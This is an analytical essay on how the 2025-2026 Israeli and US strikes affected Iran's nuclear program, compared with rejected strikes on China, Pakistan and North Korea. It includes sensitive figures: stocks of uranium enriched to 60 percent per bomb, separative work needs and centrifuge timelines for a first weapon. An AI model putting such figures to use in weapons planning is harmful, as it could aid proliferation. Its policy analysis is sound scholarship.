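Killing weapons scientists made the last steps to an Iranian bomb harder, but a bomb also needs enriched uranium. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing the plants that produced it. The United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, and that war was still going on in late November. The strikes wrecked plants that Iran had spent two decades building, but they apparently spared most of the uranium closest to weapons grade, which inspectors have not seen since.

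### What Iran had on 12 June 2025

Iran was running three enrichment plants: the main and pilot plants at Natanz, and a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western governments had exposed in 2009. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attack began. Of this, 9,040.5 kilograms was uranium hexafluoride, which can be fed directly back into centrifuges. The last column of the table shows the amount of uranium-235 divided by 25 kilograms, the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon.

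| Enrichment | Uranium held as hexafluoride | Uranium-235 in it, at most | Bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 1.9 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 12 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The figure of "about ten bombs" in news reports comes from the last row. The 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium contain 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for 10.6 bombs at 25 kilograms each. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Independent, expresses the same standard as roughly 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium per bomb. Holdren gets a higher count, 11 to 14 bombs, because he assumes only 19 to 23 kilograms of uranium-235 in each.

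The 5 percent uranium is enough for slightly more bombs than the 60 percent uranium, but by Holdren's figures, enriching it to 93 percent would take about 17,700 separative work units, nearly twelve times as many as the 60 percent stock needs. One percent of Iran's former centrifuges would take about nine to eighteen years to do this. Destroying nearly all the centrifuges therefore made the 5 percent stock almost useless for a quick bomb, but not the 60 percent stock.

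### The damage, site by site

Public knowledge of the damage comes from satellite images, Iran's letters to the IAEA and the attackers' statements. No inspector has entered a bombed plant since the first strikes, so outside observers can only infer the damage underground.

| Site | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026, by the IAEA's June report |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz: two enrichment plants | Pilot plant destroyed above ground, main plant probably wrecked | Damage to the main plant's entrance buildings and to non-nuclear buildings |
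| Fordow: one enrichment plant | Heavy bombs on the underground halls, result unseen | No damage listed |
| Isfahan: conversion and fuel plants, storage tunnels | Damage to four plants and a tunnel entrance | No damage listed |
| Khondab: heavy water plant, unfinished reactor | Damage to both | Severe damage to the heavy water plant |
| Bushehr: power reactor | No damage | Damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor |

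Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, where Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent, and the site's electricity supply. As in April 2021, the sudden loss of power could have broken many centrifuges in the underground halls without a bomb reaching them. The United States then dropped two 30,000-pound bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and twelve on Fordow. Grossi said at the time that he expected very significant damage at Fordow, because centrifuges are sensitive to vibration, but that nobody could yet assess it. *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a February 2026 Reuters story published in Dawn, gives the common view that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three working plants. President Donald Trump's claim that they "obliterated" the program goes well beyond that.

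The conversion plant at Isfahan made the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges need, and Iran also worked there on turning uranium back into metal, the form a bomb requires. American cruise missiles and Israeli bombs hit these buildings. The nearby tunnels suffered much less damage. The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* describes a hit on the entrance, while diplomats quoted by ThePrint think the tunnel complex itself escaped destruction.

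The damage from the second campaign is harder to establish. On 2 March 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board in a statement that he had no indication of hits on nuclear facilities. A day later his analysts saw the damaged entrance buildings at Natanz. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) states that the attackers hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan again, but the IAEA's June report lists new damage at only one of the three, Natanz. Because the plant there probably no longer works, wrecking its entrances would mainly make it harder for Iran to salvage equipment.

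Iran has done some building since, though its purpose is unclear. Satellite images analyzed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) show that by January 2026 Iran had put a new roof on a destroyed building at Isfahan. A satellite photograph in The Jerusalem Post shows another new roof at Natanz. Grossi later said that his agency had seen no repairs. The roofs need not contradict him, because Iran may have built them to block satellites' view of people clearing rubble and recovering equipment.

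Iran's digging at Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers from Natanz, may matter more. The mountain contains halls up to 100 meters deep in granite, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. Iran says it does no nuclear work there now, but it has not let the IAEA in. In late November Trump said any new American attack would certainly hit the mountain.

In the same week the Institute for Science and International Security described a second mountain site, at Behjatabad, 62 kilometers from both Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. According to the institute's chronology, reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, earth-moving began in December 2025 and tunnel work was visible by April 2026, during the war. The outer fence will enclose about 50 square kilometers. The site may well be a missile base, but The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) quotes the institute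 as writing that "a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out."

### What the delay estimates measure

Before anyone could have examined the underground halls, officials began announcing how long the June strikes had delayed Iran's program. The first American assessment, by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within three days of the US attack. The White House rejected it, and other parts of the government then issued much more favorable statements.

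| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked to the press | A setback of a few months |
| 25 June 2025 | John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| 25 June 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence | Years to rebuild all three sites |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | A setback of "many years" |
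| 28 June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Some centrifuges could be enriching again within months |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | A setback of one to two years |
| May 2026 | US intelligence, reported by Reuters | Nine months to a year to build a bomb, against three to six months before June 2025 |
| May 2026 | Institute for Science and International Security | Low chance of a finished weapon even in one to two years |

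Ratcliffe and Gabbard were talking about how long Iran would need to rebuild its plants, and they may be right that it would take years. Natanz and Fordow took many years to build, and Iran would now have to replace them while two air forces watched. But Iran does not need those plants for its first few bombs, so they could take years to rebuild even if the strikes set back a bomb by only a few months. For those first bombs, Iran needs the 60 percent uranium, a small hall with some surviving or newly made centrifuges, a way to turn the product into metal, and a weapon. One percent of its former centrifuges, once running, could enrich enough for the first bomb in roughly three to seven weeks.

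Whether Iran has those centrifuges is uncertain. The IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, so it could not count Iran's spare machines even before the war. The damage at Isfahan may have delayed a bomb more than the damage to the enrichment halls, since Iran must convert hexafluoride to metal before it can make a bomb core. Still, converting a few dozen kilograms is a much smaller job than making reactor fuel, and Iran might be able to do it in a hidden laboratory.

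A delay of about six months to two years seems most plausible for a first bomb, assuming Iran's leaders had wanted one at once. The low end comes from the change in the US intelligence figures. The high end allows for the difficulty of working in secret, with fewer experts and with foreign agents looking for signs of activity. The delay is longer for a larger arsenal, because Iran would run out of uranium enriched to 60 percent after about ten bombs and would then need to rebuild its enrichment industry.

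Nobody had reported an Iranian bomb by mid-November 2026, seventeen months after the first strikes. This does not disprove the shorter estimates, because they count from a decision to build a bomb, and Iran may not have started. US intelligence left its estimate unchanged, so its analysts had apparently seen little progress toward a weapon, though they may have missed something.

The 2026 war has done little to change the published estimates. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) cites experts who consider the key sites badly damaged but warn that Iran may still have uranium for up to ten bombs. They could have said almost the same a year earlier, because the June 2025 strikes had already hit most of the targets that the attackers knew about and could reach.

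### The missing uranium

Before the June 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors were in Iran's plants almost every day, and they had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency on the day of the first attack that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, answered the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material, but Iran has declared none.

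The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to sites the bombing had spared. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the stockpile. The war of 2026 stopped the remaining visits. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, a power plant that runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and is of little use for making a bomb.

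Much of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is probably still in the tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA first confirmed that Iran had stored it there on 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began. Satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance. In late January, dump trucks were piling more soil over one of the entrances, while the northernmost appeared to remain open. The soil protects the tunnel from missiles and raiding parties but also slows Iran's own access. The IAEA cannot tell what Iran removed beforehand, or through the entrance that appeared open.

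Grossi told his board in an IAEA statement of June 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors normally track each container through an unbroken record of counts, seals and cameras. IAEA guidelines call for material like Iran's to be checked every month, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Iran has now missed about seventeen of these checks. Even if Iran opened every site tomorrow, inspectors would have to find and measure everything again. If a tenth of the material were missing, that would be enough for a bomb, and Iran could say it was buried under the rubble.

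The other 8,599.6 kilograms of hexafluoride, enriched to lower levels, are also unaccounted for. American intelligence apparently lacks information it wants about the nuclear program, since the US government offered up to $20 million for such information in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program* (2026).

### The plant at Isfahan that nobody has inspected

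On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day and the visit never took place. According to the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still "does not know IFEP's exact location" (IFEP is the Isfahan plant) or whether the plant holds nuclear material.

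The IAEA might have known more about the plant if Iran had still followed a rule requiring states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021. Since the war, the agency has offered to look at the plant's design documents anywhere, even at the headquarters of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization in Tehran. Iran replied in February 2026 that attackers had struck the plant, but it gave the agency no way to check this claim.

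Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel complex as the uranium. If it is, and it survived with some centrifuges in place, Iran could in principle have both the uranium and the means to enrich it behind the same few entrances. If Iran had only cleared a hall for the plant by June 2025, the hall may be empty. Western planners have to take the first possibility seriously, but the public evidence does not show which is more likely.

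Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that Iran would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's other conditions were met. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran's envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the board that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

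The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

Iran's treaty obligations do not lapse because another country attacks it, and a country hiding a diversion of uranium would also refuse to report where its uranium is. But Iran has a military reason to refuse as well, because a truthful report would show an attacker where to strike, and Iran has no assurance that the report would be kept from its attackers. In a joint statement, Iran, Russia and China called for an end to the hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks before inspections resume. Neither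 the United States nor Israel has offered such guarantees.

### Why hedging did not deter the attack

For years, Iran kept open the option of building a bomb, partly in the hope that this would protect it from attack. Eric Brewer, a former US National Security Council official, examines why this strategy failed in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). The strategy relied on a threat to build a bomb if attacked, which scholars call deterrence by proliferation. Iranian officials made this threat openly for the first time during the regional conflict that began with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023.

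Brewer takes from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann three conditions for such a threat to work: the state can make fissile material, it has a lot at stake, and its program is not unambiguously meant for weapons. Iran arguably met all three, so its threat should have worked. Until about April 2024 the hedge also seemed to be working, since worry about Iran's next nuclear step appears to have restrained the American response to attacks by groups Iran supported.

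Iran's security rested on allied armed groups abroad, missiles and drones, and the option of building a bomb. Fighting in 2024 exposed the limits of the first two, which made the nuclear option more valuable to Iran and more alarming to its enemies. Brewer thinks Iranian leaders concluded that boasting about the option could now invite an attack. They kept it open without rushing to build a bomb, and tried to lower tensions while quietly moving weapons work forward, but Israel still attacked in June 2025.

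A deterrent threat also has to include a credible promise not to carry it out if the other side holds back. Brewer draws on work by Tristan Volpe, who argues that a state very close to a bomb can easily convince others that it might build one but struggles to convince them that it won't. So Israel could expect the danger to grow even if it did nothing, and attacking while Iran's missiles and allies were weak looked safer than waiting.

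The explanation fits the sequence of events well, though Brewer has to infer what Iran's leaders believed from their conduct and public statements. It is also hard to separate the failure of the nuclear hedge from the failure of Iran's allies and air defenses. If Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, had been intact and the air defenses had been working, the same stock of uranium might have deterred Israel for several more years. Other governments could conclude from Iran's experience that they should stay away from the nuclear threshold, or that they should cross it by building a weapon.

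### Repeated strikes, or a stronger case for a bomb

Supporters of continued strikes can point out that no known Iranian plant has enriched uranium since June 2025, whereas Iran's total stock had grown by 627 kilograms in the weeks before the strikes. The Israeli military also says it has found and bombed one new weapons site, Min Zadai. A strike that delays the program by only a year may be enough if the attacker can repeat it every year. On this view, the aim is to make each attempt to rebuild so likely to fail that Iran stops trying, or to delay the program until its government changes.

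This works only if the attackers find each new site before it has served its purpose. Satellites can readily detect excavation but show little of what happens underground. Analysts could date nearly every stage of the work at Behjatabad to within days, but they still cannot tell whether Iran is building a missile base or an enrichment plant there. A hall for one percent of Iran's former centrifuges would be much smaller and might need no new tunnel. Inspectors could have answered the question by walking in. The strikes have removed inspection, the easiest way to detect a bomb program, so the next strike depends more on spies and luck than the first one did.

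An attacker may accept the consequences of such strikes once or twice, but a policy of striking whenever Iran rebuilds also needs a government willing to accept them indefinitely. The June 2025 campaign lasted twelve days, while the one that began in February 2026 was in its ninth month in November. On 17 November American aircraft were still hitting an Iranian missile site, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). By June 2026 Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz was keeping world fuel prices high, and its drones had killed one person and injured dozens at Kuwait's main airport.

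Meanwhile the case for a bomb has become stronger inside Iran. Staying close to a bomb without building one was supposed to prevent an attack, but it has failed twice, the second time while Iran was negotiating with the United States and two days after talks in Geneva. The opening strikes of that war killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, whose religious decree against nuclear weapons was Iran's main public commitment not to build them. Iranian officials used to cite the decree when they denied wanting a bomb. There is no public evidence that his successors have decided to build one, and the fear of being caught before they finish is a serious reason not to.

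If Iran's leaders do decide to build a bomb, the attacks could have hastened it, because Iran might never have built one if it had kept hedging. If they stay undecided, or if the attackers catch the attempt, the strikes will have delayed a bomb by years but caused great harm. Much depends on the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, which the United States has demanded that Iran hand over. Without it, Iran would have to rely on the enrichment industry that the bombing destroyed.

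## Strikes considered and rejected against China, Pakistan and North Korea

The United States considered bombing nuclear facilities in China in 1963 and 1964 and in North Korea in 1994, and India came close to attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. None of these strikes took place, and China, North Korea and Pakistan all later tested nuclear weapons. North Korea is the best case for comparing delay by force with delay by agreement, because the United States had a strike plan ready but accepted a freeze monitored by inspectors instead.

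### China, 1963 to 1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale bomb program in January 1955, and China continued alone when Soviet help ended a few years later. Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified files to trace the American response in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". His arms control director recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

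In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, listed ways to force China into a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda and blockades to sabotage by Taiwanese teams, conventional air attacks, and a tactical nuclear strike on a single target. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty, and that it might well retaliate. He thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

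In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without one shouted the loudest. He also had a political reason to refuse, since news of a plot with Washington against another communist state would have badly damaged him.

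Taiwan was much keener, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, its leader's son, proposed commando raids with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. After the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, he wanted no more plans "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals". In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan called for so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

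Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, was the first civilian official to work out in detail what a Chinese bomb would change and what a strike would achieve. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive, he acknowledged that a bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack. He expected China to stay cautious and to seek mainly political gains, which Washington could limit by reassuring its allies. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the conclusion that "present policies require no change".

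In April 1964 Robert Johnson analyzed a possible strike on China's nuclear facilities. He found that an American air attack would need too many flights, and that a 100-man Taiwanese team could cause great damage but not destroy a whole facility. He also warned that Washington might not know all the targets, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses. Even a successful attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years.

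George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing even two or three large cities would devastate the United States far more than China. He also thought Robert Johnson had underestimated how much a strike would influence other countries considering a bomb. The threat to American cities was still remote in 1964, because China was years away from a missile that could reach them. The objection about other countries was stronger, and Robert Johnson had partly granted it by agreeing that destroying the Chinese program would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb.

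McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, remained drawn to preventive action. But on 15 September 1964 he and the other senior advisers agreed that a Chinese test was better than an "unprovoked unilateral" American attack. Johnson, who was campaigning as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam, approved the decision the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador again, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" for either superpower.

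Debris from China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, showed that the bomb contained highly enriched uranium. This surprised American analysts, who had assumed that China would use plutonium and had mistaken a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Much of the uranium probably came from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had called "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory material by mid-January 1964. A commando raid on Baotou that spring would have left intact the plant that mattered most for the first bomb. An air attack would have been more effective if it had included Lanzhou, which American aircraft had photographed in 1959.

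The United States had also prepared to limit the political damage from a Chinese test. In 1961 a State Department official had proposed encouraging India to test first. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, calling it a "jungle path from which I see no exit", but he approved a propaganda campaign to make a Chinese test look late and unimpressive. In September 1964 the State Department announced that a test was coming. The reaction abroad was fairly calm, except in Taiwan, which demanded a strike. President Johnson then relied on trade controls to slow the program.

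### The Soviet threat of 1969

In August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann writes that Moscow seriously considered a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry one out. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. The two governments opened border talks that October, so the threat may have helped Moscow even if it was a bluff.

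In 1963, before China had a bomb, the Soviet Union refused to join a strike on its nuclear program, at a time when it still hoped to repair relations with Beijing. By 1969 that hope had gone, and the Soviet Union considered a strike even though China now had the bomb. A government may come to see a rival's program as intolerable only after the safest time to attack it has passed.

### Pakistan, 1981 to 1988

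Pakistan built its main enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, using centrifuge designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Israel was apparently considering an attack on the plant as early as September 1979, according to a US official quoted by Rediff. Israel's bombing of Osirak in 1981 gave India an example to follow. Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta* cites the scholar W. P. S. Sidhu for the first known Indian study of a raid.

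The timing favored an attacker. US intelligence judged in 1981 that Pakistan could probably already build a workable device, but that Kahuta would not produce enough material for a test until 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Pakistan's main constraint was therefore bomb material, which it needed Kahuta to produce. India also had a reason to hurry, because Pakistan was about to receive American F-16s.

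Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had plans drawn up in 1982 for a strike on Kahuta. In February 1983 Indian officers secretly went to Israel to buy equipment for jamming Kahuta's air defenses, according to a book summarized in Dawn's *Israel planned to hit Kahuta from India's Jamnagar base*. That autumn Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, met the Indian nuclear scientist Raja Ramanna in Vienna and warned him that if India hit Kahuta, Pakistan would hit the nuclear research center at Trombay. India put the plan on hold.

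Pakistan's threat to retaliate against Trombay was serious because a few aircraft could do more harm there than India could do by destroying Kahuta. Kahuta held uranium gas, which is toxic but only weakly radioactive. Trombay had working reactors on the edge of Mumbai, and their fuel contained far more dangerous material.

According to the same book, Israel then offered to carry out the raid itself, with its jets taking off from an Indian base at Jamnagar. Business Recorder repeats the book's claim that Gandhi approved this in March 1984, and that both countries backed off after the CIA warned Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq. Fuhrmann also describes a planned joint operation with Israel that was called off at the last minute. The Israeli offer is less certain than the Indian planning because the newspaper accounts of it all go back to one book.

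US records published in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) show that American officials worried about an Indian "pre-emptive strike". According to Pakistan Today's *India, Israel almost attacked Kahuta*, the US ambassador promised Zia on 16 September 1984 that the United States would alert Pakistan at once if it saw India preparing to attack. This promise made a surprise attack much harder. Washington opposed Pakistan's bomb but needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

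Rajiv Gandhi, who succeeded his mother after her assassination that October, again considered a strike in 1986 and 1987. By then Kahuta had probably made enough uranium for a bomb, so destroying it would have done more to limit Pakistan's arsenal than to delay its first weapon. Indian officials also feared that "the international community would condemn us", in a remark Fuhrmann quotes.

In December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. The agreement doesn't limit what happens inside the facilities, and nobody checks the lists. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed about two weeks later.

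No public source gives an official estimate of how long a raid on Kahuta would have delayed Pakistan's bomb. Pakistan started the project in 1976, so the plant took about seven years to become able to make enough material for a bomb. Its engineers would have rebuilt faster, since they had the designs and the experience, but foreign suppliers might have been more reluctant. A successful raid in 1982 might have delayed the bomb by three to six years, and one in 1987 by much less.

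### North Korea, 1994

North Korea had a small plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, the model for the one Syria later built at al-Kibar. Washington considered force against it more than once. In the early 1990s Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told South Korean and Japanese leaders not to discuss "military measures" because this could endanger the first diplomatic efforts, according to the National Security Archive's *Bush 43 Chose Diplomacy over Military Force North Korea* (2017).

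In the spring of 1994, North Korea prepared to unload the reactor's fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, describes the American strike plan in FRONTLINE's *Ashton Carter* (2003). Aircraft or cruise missiles would have hit the reactor, the fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. The planners were confident that they could bury the plutonium without spreading radioactive dust and set the program back "many years".

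They were much less sure what North Korea would do next. It had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of guns aimed at Seoul. Carter expected the United States and South Korea to win a war within weeks, but with "many, many tens of thousands" of deaths. The Pentagon estimated that 52,000 Americans would be killed or wounded in the first three months, along with 490,000 South Korean military casualties, according to an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews. South Korea's defense minister told his American counterpart, William Perry, that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable released by the National Security Archive (2014).

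Ashton Carter thought the risk of a strike was worth taking. Perry put the plan aside without rejecting it and turned to sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. In June, Perry was asking President Bill Clinton to send more troops to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea, as Perry recounts in FRONTLINE's *William Perry* (2003). Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had offered to stop work at Yongbyon in exchange for reactors less suited to making bombs.

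The resulting Agreed Framework, signed in October 1994, froze the whole complex under continuous IAEA inspection. The United States and its allies promised two power reactors and, until those were ready, shipments of fuel oil. North Korea would dismantle Yongbyon once the new reactors had reached a certain stage. The two governments also aimed for normal diplomatic relations, but opposition in Congress kept Clinton from making much progress.

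The freeze stopped the small reactor as well as work on two larger reactors and a second reprocessing line. Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* estimates that the larger reactors and the second line would have let North Korea make up to 30 more bombs a year. North Korea never finished either of the larger reactors.

But North Korea was also secretly working to enrich uranium, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the United States stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and separated the plutonium from the old fuel rods. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

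Perry thinks both sides could have kept to the agreement until the oil shipments stopped. The uranium work was still at an early stage, while the plutonium could be ready in weeks or months, so ending the freeze over uranium gave North Korea back its quicker route to a bomb. A history published by the Center for American Progress points out, however, that a uranium bomb is much easier to assemble than a plutonium one. This was a good reason to demand an end to the secret program, but a weaker reason to stop the oil before securing the plutonium.

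### Eight years of freeze compared with a strike

North Korea was a few months from extracting the plutonium in 1994 and did not extract it until 2003. The freeze therefore held back five or six bombs' worth of material for about eight years. Inspectors were at Yongbyon the whole time, so this delay is better established than the delay from any strike. The table compares it with the delay planners expected from the rejected strikes and the likely effect of attacks that took place.

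| Action | Time gained or expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on China, rejected in 1964 | 4 to 5 years | State Department forecast |
| Strike on Yongbyon, set aside in 1994 | "Many years" | The planners' aim |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 to 2002 | About 8 years for the plutonium in the fuel rods | Inspectors on site |
| Osirak, 1981 | A few years at most, perhaps a loss | Reconstruction from Iraqi and American sources |
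| Al-Kibar, 2007 | At least several years | No sign of a second reactor |
| Stuxnet, from about 2007 | A few months to a year of low-enriched uranium | IAEA production figures |
| Bombing of Iran, June 2025 | 6 months to 2 years for a first bomb | Intelligence estimates and the surviving uranium |

The delay to North Korea's first bomb may have been shorter than eight years. Its engineers could work on the weapon during the freeze, and the 2006 test was so weak that they had probably not mastered the design even then. If they could not have built a bomb before 1998, about four of the eight years would have passed without one anyway. American intelligence also suspected that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before 1994, and the freeze did not affect that material.

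The agreement's effect on the size of the arsenal is clearer. Carter estimated in 2003 that without it North Korea would already have had "several tens" of weapons. The small reactor makes material for roughly one bomb a year, by the rule of thumb used for Syria. Over eight years it would have added about eight bombs' worth to the five or six in the rods, so Carter must have assumed that at least one of the larger reactors would also have been running. That is plausible, since North Korea was already building them.

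A strike might have gained about as much time. Syria needed roughly six years to build a similar reactor, and a replacement at Yongbyon would have had to run for about a year to make enough plutonium for a bomb. If the strike had also buried the fuel rods for good, and North Korea had rebuilt in the same way, the delay would have been about seven years. But North Korea could have dug out the rods or put more effort into uranium with no inspectors there to notice, and the strike might also have started a war.

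The freeze's main weakness was that it left the fuel rods in North Korea. American teams spent years packing them for storage and eventual removal, but the rods were still there when the deal collapsed, and North Korea needed only months to use them. Removing them early would have made the delay longer and harder to reverse.

### Why the attackers held back

In all three cases, the states considering strikes feared retaliation, even without nuclear weapons. China could attack Taiwan, Pakistan could bomb Trombay, and North Korea could shell Seoul. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) found that across many cases this fear does not generally deter attacks, but there is fairly direct evidence that it did in the Indian and North Korean cases.

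Gaps in intelligence mattered most in China, where Washington had not identified all the sites and did not know what some of the known ones did. India knew where Kahuta was, and the Americans knew Yongbyon building by building. However, in *The Crisis Last Time* in The New York Times, Carter and Perry recall suspicions of nuclear work elsewhere, which later proved correct. North Korea also eventually built a hidden enrichment hall.

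The main argument against striking China was also that the delay would be short. Robert Johnson thought four or five years was too little to justify the political damage and the risk of war. The Yongbyon planners expected a longer delay, but their plan was still not carried out.

In each case another government's position also discouraged a strike. Washington wanted Soviet consent to strike China and never got it. The United States had promised to warn Pakistan of an Indian attack. In Korea, most of the dead would have been citizens of South Korea, a U.S. ally whose defense minister considered war unthinkable. After President George W. Bush refused to bomb Syria's al-Kibar reactor, Israel bombed it alone, partly because Syria could do far less harm to Israel than North Korea could do to South Korea.

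### Whether the feared consequences came true

Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. After its test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not use them as cover for conquest. Within eight years of the test, an American president visited Beijing. Robert Johnson's forecast was much more accurate than Kennedy's. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good", which is probably right, though not certain.

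The fear that the bomb would spread proved more accurate. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China. Pakistan had started its own program in 1972, after losing a war to India, and sped it up in response to the Indian test. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the IR-1 centrifuges that Stuxnet attacked were based on a Pakistani model. A raid on Kahuta might have kept him too busy to sell anything, but he would still have had the designs. A five-year delay in China might not have stopped India either, which had lost a border war to China in 1962.

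India and Pakistan have fought since testing nuclear weapons, but neither has used them. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers seized positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and in May 2025 the two air forces struck each other's territory. Both conflicts stayed limited. Having the bomb may have encouraged Pakistan to risk the 1999 seizure, and the danger of nuclear war probably helped to end both conflicts.

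In 2003 Carter and Perry warned that a North Korean bomb could weaken the defense of South Korea, lead one Asian country after another to get nuclear weapons, or end up with terrorists. Japan and South Korea still have no nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that terrorists have obtained any from North Korea. But North Korea helped Syria build the al-Kibar reactor. In 2010 it shelled a South Korean island, though it had attacked the South many times before it had a bomb. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the National Committee on North Korea, describes a growing stock of bomb material and a doctrine of using nuclear weapons early in a war.

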